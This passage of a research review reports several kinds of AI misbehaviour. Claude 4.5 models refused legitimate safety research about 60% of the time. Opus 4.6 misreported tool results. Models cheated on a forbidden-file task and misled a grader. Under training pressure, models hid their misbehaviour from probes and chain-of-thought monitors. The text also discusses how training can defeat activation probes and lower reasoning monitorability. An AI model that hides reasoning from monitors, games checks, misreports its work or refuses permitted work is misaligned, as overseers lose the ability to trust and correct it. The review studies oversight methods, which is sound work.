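for an activation (a, b). The two activations with the concept score c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂), which average c. The two without it score c + (w₁ − w₂) and c − (w₁ − w₂), which also average c. If the probe worked, one group would score above some threshold and the other below it, and their averages couldn't be equal. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent, so a probe that can compute products separates the cases perfectly.

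Level 4 matters because the network can do that multiplication, and a later layer may turn the product back into a single number that an ordinary linear probe can read. At level 5, another model may recognise that an answer is harmful, but this doesn't show that anyone can read harmfulness from the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

Something like the product case occurred in one of the image models trained on birds and backgrounds. The researchers used an existing technique to erase the background from a middle layer while the rest of the network kept training. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A nonlinear probe could still detect the background at that layer, scoring above 0.98, while the original probe scored 0.44 and a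 new linear probe 0.59, both close to guessing. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

Fel and colleagues' own penalties on reliance, which leave a concept in place but reduce its effect on the decision, kept the original probe at 0.98 or above at that layer. At the last layer, some penalties left the original probe almost perfect, but with the most accurate ones even a new nonlinear probe failed, so the background had probably disappeared from that layer. That is good for a developer who only wants to classify birds, but bad for one who needs to check later whether the background is influencing anything.

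### Toxic comments

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran one of the early tests on a language model. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate program classified 23% of the model's replies as toxic.

In the first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the researchers paired the most and least toxic replies for preference training. In one version, the text classifier ranked the replies. In the others, one probe or the average of ten probes ranked them using the model's activations. After training, the researchers tested two held-out probes, which they had trained beforehand but never used for ranking, and two new probes trained on the changed model.

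| Ranked by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes used for ranking also kept working, with an AUROC of about 0.98. Surprisingly, training that didn't use the activations (first row) damaged the probes more than training based on them did. If that result is general, keeping interpretability tools out of training doesn't guarantee that they will work afterwards, because any training can rearrange a model's activations.

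This result may not generalize. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and warn that the measurements are noisy. A less toxic model also produces fewer toxic replies to test a probe on. Wehner and Fritz can't tell whether the probe-trained model stopped representing toxic ideas or still represented them but wrote more polite text.

In the second experiment, the model trained directly on toxic comments, with the probe's score added to the loss as a penalty. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. The training probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 in the run without a penalty, and a new probe reached 0.97.

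An AUROC can miss one kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that before training, toxic replies scored 3 and 4, harmless ones scored 0 and 1, and any score above 2 set off an alarm. If training lowers the toxic scores to 1.5 and 1.8 and the harmless ones to −1 and 0, the AUROC is still perfect, but no toxic reply sets off the alarm. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened in the second experiment, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

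### What is frozen, and where the gradient goes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, found that training against a frozen probe fails. Fel and colleagues, and Prasad and colleagues in their work on hallucinations, got some of their best results by reading a direction on a frozen copy of the model. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because "frozen" describes the probe in the first study and the model being read in the other two.

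Libon and colleagues froze only the probe. The model being trained wrote an answer, the probe read that same model's activations, and the gradient passed back through the probe's score into the model's weights. In the medical example, this trains the network to lower the first number. Training can do that by making the model write about something else, or by changing (3, 1) into (1, 3) without changing the text, which lowers the score just as much. With frozen harmfulness probes, the training loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40 for both models.

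In the frozen-copy method, the model in training writes an answer, and the researchers run the text through a copy of the original model that stays fixed throughout training. A probe or a fixed direction scores the copy's activations, and the score serves as a reward. No gradient passes through the score, and changes in the trained model's own activations can't directly affect it. The same text always produces the same activations in the copy, so the model can improve its score only by writing a different text. Training can still find useless texts that score well, such as the moralising passages in the harmlessness experiment, but a person can spot them by reading them.

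Libon and colleagues still used the probe's gradient to train the model, but they didn't keep the probe frozen. After every update to the model, they trained the probe a little further on the new activations, so that it kept tracking the concept as the model's representation of it changed. Compliance with harmful requests fell sharply, and in a separate experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter model contradicted its stated beliefs less often under pressure. New linear probes trained on the finished models had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. Libon and colleagues conclude that developers can train models this way without losing oversight, and they present the result as evidence against a categorical ban.

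Their conclusion holds at level 2. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness training and also tested level 1. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on one model and to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, on the other. When they continued one run to 400 updates, the AUROC fell to 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

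The table below gives Fel and colleagues' results for the original probe in two of their experiments. The first row of each pair shows training in which the gradient passes through the score, and the second shows training that uses the score only as a reward or as a deduction from a reward. The forbidden file experiment is measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on examples with cheating and its accuracy on examples without it.

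| What training discouraged | How the score entered training | Original probe before | Original probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | Gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Opening the forbidden file | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers | Gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Harmful answers | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |

When the gradient passed through the trained model's activations, the original harmfulness probe failed whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it. To test the gradient's effect more directly, they took a method that scored harmfulness on a frozen copy and added a penalty whose gradient ran through the trained model's own activations. The original probe's AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.67 on one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 on the other.

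The two studies agree on the facts. If the gradient can reach the activations that a fixed probe reads, the probe's reading may improve while the behaviour stays bad. A probe that is updated as the model changes can change the behaviour, but the developer has to train a new probe afterwards. Using a probe's score only as a reward damages the original probe much less. Wehner and Fritz's experiments fit the same pattern. Their preference training used probes only to choose between finished replies and left those probes intact, while their gradient-based penalty slightly weakened its probe.

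Gentler methods can still do harm. In the file experiment, the original probe's error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 13% even without a gradient. If a company ran that probe on a million honest actions a day, and it erred equally often on honest and dishonest actions, false alarms would rise from 20,000 to over 100,000 a day. New probes restored accuracy to 97% or 98% in every version.

The results from hallucination training are more favourable. Prasad and colleagues report that after about 360 steps of training, probes fitted to the original model worked equally well on the trained model's activations. Developers can therefore run the probes on the trained model while it is in use, without also running a copy of the original.

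The reliance penalty that prevented sycophancy does use gradients from the model being trained, but the original direction's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93, and a new linear probe was perfect throughout. The penalty discourages the model from using the concept in its decision, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it represents the concept.

### Probes that are retrained during training

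Before most of these results appeared, Nanda predicted that regularly retrained probes would be more dangerous than frozen ones. He reasoned that if training defeats a frozen probe, somebody can probably train another one afterwards, but training against a probe that is retrained every hundred steps may produce a model whose concepts no simple probe can read. He added that retraining would probably make the method more effective.

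He was right about effectiveness, at least for harmfulness, where only the updated probes changed the behaviour much. But the damage he feared didn't appear. Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every step, and new linear probes still worked. When Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment, a nonlinear probe did only 0.02 to 0.04 better than a linear one. The gap was similar in a model trained without any penalty for harm, so there was little sign of a concept that only nonlinear probes could find.

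In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues found the result that Nanda feared. They repeatedly located an unwanted feature and removed its direction from one layer. When they did this every twenty steps or less often, the feature kept returning in a form that a linear probe could read. When they did it every ten steps or more often, a linear probe recovered almost none of the feature, but a nonlinear probe recovered 99% of its variation, and the network was still using it.

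The difference may come from what the task rewards. The artificial network needed the unwanted feature to do well. Its best possible accuracy was 81% with the feature and 65% without it, so training kept pushing the network to bring the feature back. A chatbot that a probe penalises for harmful answers can write something else. Nanda makes a similar argument: an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but much less so if the model has an acceptable alternative. If so, probe training should be safest where good behaviour barely lowers the model's score, and riskiest where cheating is the only way to score highly. None of these experiments tested a language model in that second situation. The puzzles with the forbidden file could be solved honestly for full marks.

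A commenter on Nanda's essay made a different prediction, that rewards would do more harm than gradients. The commenter reasoned that a gradient through one probe would probably break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach a model to think in ways that no probe would detect. The evidence so far suggests the opposite, but the training runs were short and, apart from some of the sycophancy experiments, the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues warn that longer training can degrade the original probe even when the scoring model is frozen, and they leave open whether their results hold for the largest models.

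### Testing the model and the probe separately

After training, neither a failed probe nor a low monitor score is enough to show whether the bad behaviour survived. In the file experiment, the version with the gradient ruined the original probe, yet the model had almost stopped opening the file. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained models against several monitors and found that runs with the same near-zero score cheated in 9% to 94% of attempts. A developer therefore has to measure the model's behaviour without relying on the score used in training, and test separately which probes still work.

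To find out whether a probe still works after the model has been trained, researchers have to run it on labelled examples, because the model's internal geometry alone can't show this. When Fel and colleagues trained one model with the frozen-copy reward, the direction between harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

The choice of examples is a weakness in the evidence so far. The trained model hardly ever cheated, so the researchers had little choice but to test the cheating probe by running records of the original model's attempts through the trained model. This shows only that the probe detects the old kind of cheating. If the trained model had found a new kind, the records wouldn't contain it. Libon and colleagues likewise tested their new probes on examples from the same collection as the training data, and reported results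 for the best layer.

Retraining a probe takes little computing power, but it requires labelled examples and access to the new model's activations. A developer's staff have both. If training changed how the model represents a concept, outside auditors who had to rely on a probe from an earlier version would be the first to get unreliable results.

### Written reasoning

The same problem arises with a model's chain of thought. A person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to fake a test result, and developers may be tempted to penalise the model whenever such a plan appears. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied this approach. According to Zhou and Tao's summary of the finding, the penalty can remove the visible evidence faster than it removes the behaviour, so the model may still cheat even when its reasoning looks clean.

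Circumvention is harder to undo when researchers rely on the model's written reasoning than when they use a probe. A researcher can fit a new probe to find a concept that has moved to another direction in the activations. But if the model no longer writes its plan down, even a better reader can't find it in the text, and the researcher has to examine the activations or watch what the model does.

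OpenAI says it hides a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its answers, so that training doesn't reward reasoning for looking good. This removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but not all of it. Zhou and Tao cite work in which training on outputs alone still made the reasoning less revealing, and the effect carried over to other tasks. Fel and colleagues add that training that rewards only the final result does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

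GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the most prominent case of a decline in monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), the model's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how far people can monitor its reasoning, and says that it did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most answer lengths. The measure is how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves, according to the same documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). OpenAI tested this both under normal conditions and in trials that encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

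OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, that OpenAI has found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The lower rate of violations is reassuring about the situations OpenAI tested, but monitoring matters most in situations it didn't test, so weaker monitoring is a real loss there. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) points out that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

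Nobody has shown publicly that training on the reasoning caused the decline, and there are other possible causes. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm among safety researchers that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its work in activations before it writes a word. The researchers' main complaint was that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, rather than that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable, because even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might".

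## Can users improve a system when they see its reasons?

Users often notice a fault before the developer does, and they may know the subject better, but they normally can't retrain the model. Since at least 2010, researchers have tried showing users the reasons for a prediction and letting them correct those reasons to repair the model. Most experiments used small classifiers that sort messages or pictures and whose reasons fit on a screen.

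### Explanatory debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that explains each prediction to the user, who then corrects the explanation instead of only the answer. Explanations should be true to the model and cover everything it uses, without overwhelming the reader. Users should be able to correct an explanation directly, see what each correction changes and undo it, and the system should always act on their corrections.

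Some of these principles conflict. For example, a list of the ten most important features out of 10,000 is readable but incomplete. The researchers avoided this conflict by choosing a simple model and starting it with only ten words.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program that sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. One panel shows which words in a message affected the prediction, with more influential words in larger type. Another lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to give a word more or less weight.

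The classifier uses a method called naive Bayes. For each word w and folder c, it estimates how likely the word is to appear in that folder:

P(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages. p is a number of imaginary appearances, normally 1, added so that a word missing from the folder doesn't get a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses. A user changes p by dragging a bar. To classify a message, the program multiplies together the probabilities of the message's words and the folder's share of all training messages, then compares the results for the two folders.

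Suppose the classifier uses four words, which together appear 16 times in each of two equal-sized folders. "Ice" appears once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball one. "Fans" appears three times in the hockey folder and eleven times in the baseball one. A new message about hockey contains only "ice" and "fans". The classifier wrongly files it under baseball, so the user drags up the hockey bar for "ice", which adds ten imaginary appearances.

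| | P(ice) | P(fans) | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, before | 2/20 = 0.10 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.020 | 40% |
| Baseball, before | 1/20 = 0.05 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.030 | 60% |
| Hockey, after | 12/30 = 0.40 | 4/30 = 0.13 | 0.053 | 64% |
| Baseball, after | 1/20 = 0.05 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.030 | 36% |

The message now goes to the hockey folder. If the user had only moved it there by hand, the classifier would have counted both "fans" and "ice" as evidence for hockey, because a label doesn't show which word was the reason. But her correction has the side effect of making "fans" less likely under hockey, since the word probabilities within a folder must add up to 1. The probability of hockey for a message containing only "fans" therefore drops from 25% to 18%.

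### Testing EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty participants used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

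| Average result | Labels only | Full prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy with a small set of words (F1) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with all words in the labelled messages (F1) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

F1 measures accuracy, penalising both missed messages and wrongly included ones, and a perfect score is 1. People with the full prototype did better on the classifier they worked with. But when the researchers rebuilt each person's classifier from every word in the messages they had labelled, the label-only group did better. That group had labelled almost four times as many messages in the same half hour. Each action with the full prototype improved the classifier more, up to twice as much, so correcting reasons is most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

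The understanding scores need some caution because only the full-prototype group received a panel of the words the classifier used in the test. People had to explain how a similar classifier would sort twelve short messages, and the full-prototype group's advantage came mostly from words the panel listed that had no obvious connection to the topic. Few people in either group understood that folder size also affects the prediction. Across both groups, people who understood more tended to have slightly better classifiers (a correlation of 0.28).

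The study also can't separate the effect of showing reasons from the effect of letting people change them, because the full prototype did both and the other version did neither.

### Explanations without a way to act on them

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately in two experiments with 180 people each, again using messages about hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. In each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could correct the label, and a third could name three words that the model should use.

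The first experiment used a weak model, trained on 16 emails and right 76.5% of the time. People who saw its reasons were more frustrated and trusted it less. When explaining how frustrated they would be to use the model, 81% of them said it wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw no reasons. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration. Showing reasons without allowing feedback was therefore the worst combination, although there was no statistical evidence that it did harm beyond the separate effects of its two parts.

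The researchers applied the corrections only after the experiment. Corrections to words raised accuracy to 86.2%, and corrections to labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing the model's reasons changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This weakens the case for explanatory debugging, since it suggests that people needed a way to say which words matter but didn't need to see which words the model was using. But the task was easy, because most people can guess which words suggest hockey. They would be unlikely to guess, without seeing its reasons, that a classifier recognises horses by a line of text in the corner of the picture.

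Many participants also wrongly assumed that the system would correct its own mistakes. Among those who had no way to give feedback, 53% predicted that the model would correctly sort an email it had got wrong earlier. One wrote that "these programs get better as they function", a belief that gives users less reason to report faults.

### When corrections don't help

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether people improve a model when they adjust it one piece at a time. They recruited 25 people with training or experience in machine learning and gave each a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Participants saw 56 words one at a time and decided whether the model should keep using each. For every word, the screen showed how well the model would score with and without it.

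Those scores came from 100 reviews set aside for the purpose, on which the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that had not been used in the decisions, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. A fall that small could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that the corrections did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

The first set of scores was misleading because it came from only 100 reviews. In a sample that small, a word can look useless just because it appears in two or three unusual reviews. Removing it raises the model's score on the sample but makes the model slightly worse on other reviews. Participants' own sense of whether a word sounded positive or negative influenced their decisions about three times as much as the scores did. They also had little room to improve the model, since they could remove at most 56 of its roughly 6,460 words and phrases.

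Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations, varying the data, the learning method and the way a simulated user made decisions. On average, the changes helped when the model had 500 examples to learn from and hurt when it had 5,000. The other two studies fit this pattern. EluciDebug started with ten labelled messages. In the second experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, the model had learned from 200 emails instead of 16 and was right 94.4% of the time. Corrections to words added only 1.4 points to its accuracy, compared with 9.7 for the model trained on 16 emails.

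A user's reasons therefore seem to substitute for missing data. A company with millions of labelled messages would gain little average accuracy by asking users which words matter. But one user may know something the company's data don't contain, such as that her team has just named a project after a hockey club. The project may be over before she has received enough messages for the classifier to learn this from labels.

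### Marking what a model should ignore

Explanatory interactive learning is meant for cases where collecting more data doesn't help because all the data contain the same spurious correlation. The model makes a prediction and shows which parts of the input it relied on, a person marks the parts that should not matter, and further training makes the model rely on them less.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, enforce such marks by adding a penalty to the training loss:

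loss = prediction error + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · g_nd)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

A_nd is 1 if the person has marked part d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. g_nd is a gradient that measures how much the sum of the model's log-probabilities over the possible answers would change if that part of the input changed slightly. The last term is a common penalty on large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the two penalties.

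Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, one for a leaf and one for the background, with gradients of 0.5 and 2. If a person marks the background, A is (0, 1) and the middle sum is

(0 × 0.5)² + (1 × 2)² = 4

If training reduces the background gradient from 2 to 0.5, the sum falls to 0.25. The leaf's gradient is not penalized, so the model can rely on the leaf as much as the task requires. Fel and colleagues used the same principle to reduce sycophancy in OLMo, but they penalized reliance on concepts in the activations.

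Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to plant disease in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones. Heatmaps showed that a network was relying partly on the nutrient gel around the leaf samples, which is of no use for diagnosing a plant in a field. When the researchers marked the area outside the leaf as irrelevant and added the penalty, the network relied more on the leaf itself.

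An ordinary accuracy test shows little benefit from such a repair, and a network that ignores the gel may even score lower on pictures from the same laboratory. To measure the benefit, researchers need pictures in which the shortcut no longer works, such as the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

A person can also mark only what she can see and point to. The gel lies outside the leaf, so a mask can cover it. If the diseased leaves had been photographed under a slightly different lamp, the difference would affect every pixel, so a mask that removed it would also cover the leaf. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that explain a decision in terms of concepts instead of pixels, so a person could in principle tell the model to ignore brightness.

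The same review sorts methods by how they apply a correction. Besides adding a penalty, a system can change the model's parameters directly (as EluciDebug does), adjust the model's output afterwards, or change the training data. *LIMEADE* (2020) takes the last approach. It shows users understandable features behind a prediction, accepts advice about those features, and turns the advice into artificial training examples for the original model. Users can therefore correct a model whose internal features would mean nothing to them.

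### Changing a system that other people share

A user's corrections to EluciDebug affect only her own mail folders. She decides where her messages belong, and if she makes a bad correction, she bears the consequences and can undo it. Corrections to a bank's loan model would affect everyone who applies.

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) adapted explanatory debugging to this situation in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*. In workshops, they discussed invented loan applications with twelve people in the United States, Britain and Japan who had applied for loans themselves. Two of the invented applicants, a man and a woman, had very similar details, but the system accepted him and rejected her. Participants wanted to know everything the model used and how much each item counted, and to compare similar applicants who had received different decisions.

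The researchers built a prototype from these requests and tested it online with 388 people. The model multiplied each of 26 applicant attributes by a weight, added the results, and turned the total into a probability of acceptance. Users could mark a decision as fair or unfair and drag the weights to suggest changes.

Suppose an applicant who works part-time has a total of −0.5, so the model gives her a 38% probability and rejects her. A user thinks the weight for part-time work is too negative and changes it from −2 to −1. If the attribute is 1 for anyone who works part-time, her total rises to 0.5 and her probability to 62%, so the model accepts her. The same change adds 1 to the total of every other part-time worker, including some who may be unable to repay. A user looking at only one application can't judge whether the change is an improvement.

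The prototype didn't update the model while people used it, so participants couldn't learn from the effects of their own changes. Nakao and colleagues applied the suggestions afterwards, in offline experiments. There is also no obvious right answer to check the changes against, because people disagree about what is fair, whereas every message in the hockey experiments had a correct folder. Nakao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to rate an algorithm as fairer if it decided in their favour, even when it was biased against particular groups.

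Kulesza and colleagues' principle that a system should always honour feedback is therefore hard to apply to a shared system. Two users may change the same weight in opposite directions, and some may change it for personal gain. The bank would have to decide whose corrections to accept and test the result on many applicants, so the users' role would be to report faults and propose repairs.

### Showing users a chatbot's picture of them

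A chatbot has no short list of words with weights that a user could adjust. Researchers have instead used probes to show users a few of the concepts that the model represents.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed users what a chatbot had inferred about them. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel next to the conversation displayed these estimates and updated them as the user wrote. Users could change an estimate to correct it or to see how the answers would differ, and the system then steered the activations to match the new value.

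The probes that read an attribute most accurately were less effective at changing the answers, so the researchers trained a second set for that purpose. Fel and colleagues later saw something similar in their image models.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They generally liked seeing the chatbot's estimates of them and felt more in control when they could change them. Some noticed that the chatbot's answers depended on these estimates. This is useful evidence of how people respond to such a display, but the group was small, and their impressions don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

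A dashboard like this could help with some real faults. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, it had apparently classified the user as a non-native speaker. A user who could see that classification might have corrected it and received an answer in English. But her correction would have applied only to her conversation. To repair the model for everyone, the developer would have to collect such corrections, notice that many concerned the same mistake, and look for the cause. Customers also can't build the dashboard themselves, because they can't read the model's activations.

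### Correcting a model in plain language

Experts in law or medicine may know exactly what is wrong with an answer without knowing anything about activations, so a tool for them would have to accept corrections in words.

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that groups a model's prompts and answers by concept and lets people write rules about them. For example, a rule might remove the graphic details from any answer that contains violence. In a test, the tool helped twelve AI safety experts write rules for problems such as wrong assumptions about gender. The experts worked from the model's outputs, so they could describe what was wrong without finding out why it happened.

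Other recent systems let people change the reasons, at least in principle. Steerling-8B has labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down. With NLAs, an expert could edit the written description of an activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their rhyming experiment. But some details in these descriptions are false, so a doctor might correct a statement about a drug that appeared only in the description and had no effect on the model's answer.

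### Ratings without reasons

The feedback most chatbot users can give is much simpler, just a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A rating applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which part was good or bad, just as moving a message to the hockey folder doesn't show which word was the reason.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explains that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

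This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the update changed several things at once, so the ratings may account for only part of the effect. OpenAI also explained why its checks didn't stop the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model was specifically for sycophancy.

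Asking users for reasons might have helped with the more obvious flattery. A user who found the praise excessive could have said so while still approving of the facts. But many people who enjoy agreement probably don't notice that it affects their ratings, and they would have given another reason. The pattern might then be visible only to someone who compared many highly rated and poorly rated answers, as Bhalla and colleagues did with Dolci. The developer can make that comparison because it has all the ratings, while users see only their own conversations.

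## What have developers changed in real systems after looking inside?

Users who find a fault in a chatbot have to wait for its developer to fix it. The developer has the model's weights, training data and ratings, so it could carry out every step from noticing something odd inside the model to repairing it. Researchers have done this with small open models. It is harder to tell whether companies do it with the models they sell, because most of the evidence is what they choose to publish.

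With each new model, Anthropic releases a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. Two of these, the *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describe at length what researchers saw in the model's activations. The table shows how much of the process, from finding a problem to fixing it, is on record for the main cases.

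| Fault | How it came to light | Cause | Deliberate change | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: replies in the wrong language | Testing and pilot customers | Probably mismatched prompts and answers | Not on record | No figures |
| Opus 4.6: misreported tool results | Automated tests | In one example, an answer worked out before the tool ran | Not on record | Released model still does it at times |
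| Opus 4.6: switching between two answers | Review of training transcripts | Wrong answer key | Not on record | Absent from ordinary pilot use |
| Mythos Preview: misleading a grader | NLA descriptions | Unknown | Unclear | Later models still reason about graders |
| Mythos Preview: reckless actions | Internal use and training transcripts | Partly training data that rewarded them | Unclear | Rarer and milder in the final version |
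| Claude 4.5 models: refusing safety research | Outside testers | Requests resemble misuse | Yes, without details | Refusals fell from about 60% to 14% |
| Claude 4.5 models: deferring to governments | Comparing answers across languages | Not given | Targeted training | Much smaller gap between languages |

In the two cases with both a deliberate change and a new measurement, people noticed the fault from the model's behaviour, without looking inside.

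### Replies in the wrong language

The clearest case of a diagnosis that started from activations concerns a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in a different language from the user's. A few outside customers who tried those versions had complained about it. In Anthropic's main example, a user wrote in English at three in the morning that they were drinking vodka, their mother was asleep in the next room and they felt like dying. The model replied in Russian, which a person in that state might not have been able to read.

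Before the release, researchers examined the message with a tool that, like an NLA, describes activations in free text. The description already mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka", and suggested broken English translated from Russian at "sitting". An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". The researchers then searched the descriptions from five conversations, each with a different wrong language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish), for the names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the model began writing it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all. The researchers needed this comparison because such tools invent details, and one that mentioned foreign languages at random would have produced a few matches by chance.

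Because the language appeared early, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated answers, and they later found such pairs. A model trained on these pairs can predict the answer's language only from traces the original language left in the translation, so it would learn to check any English prompt for those traces.

None of Anthropic's accounts of the case reports what happened next. The February system card places the fault in "earlier versions" and doesn't mention the mismatched data. The research paper, published in May, reports that the data was found but doesn't mention a repair. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that NLAs helped to find the training data "that caused this" and lists the case among examples of how the tool has improved Claude's safety and reliability. A reader could easily take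 this to mean that Anthropic fixed the data and the fault went away. The Decoder's news report on the research, *AI safety tests have a new problem*, says only that the data turned out to exist.

Anthropic may well have deleted the pairs, since it had little reason to keep them. The released model probably rarely or never replies in a foreign language by mistake, since Anthropic reports the fault only in earlier versions. But Anthropic does not say how often such replies occurred before or after, and later training could have suppressed them even if the pairs stayed in the data.

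An error in the training data also explains a fault that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one training transcript, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 but wrote 48, even after noticing the mistake. Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and an attribution graph supported this by tracing the 48 to a feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem.

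Anthropic doesn't mention a repair in its account of the case, though the obvious one is to correct the answer key. It had seen the same behaviour in the previous model, Opus 4.5. It did not see the behaviour when people used Opus 4.6 for ordinary work, and doesn't expect it to appear often outside training.

### Misreported tool results

A rigged tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that it had returned 491. The first readings showed features related to deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misleading the user on purpose. The attribution graph suggested the more innocent explanation given earlier, that an answer the model had already computed outweighed the tool's.

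Anthropic also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This supports the view that the model recognised the discrepancy after giving its answer.

Looking inside the model changed Anthropic's opinion of this fault, but there is no sign that it changed the model. Anthropic lists falsified tool results among the faults of the released Opus 4.6, and judged that none of the problems it found was serious enough to affect the release. The finding matters for that judgement because a model that deceives on purpose is more likely to deceive elsewhere, though a user who relies on the reported result suffers the same harm whatever the cause.

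The innocent explanation also accounts for only part of the fault. It assumes the model had already worked out the right answer, which it can do for a simple sum. But Opus 4.6 sometimes falsifies results when a tool fails completely, and then it may have no earlier answer.

### Reasoning about a grader

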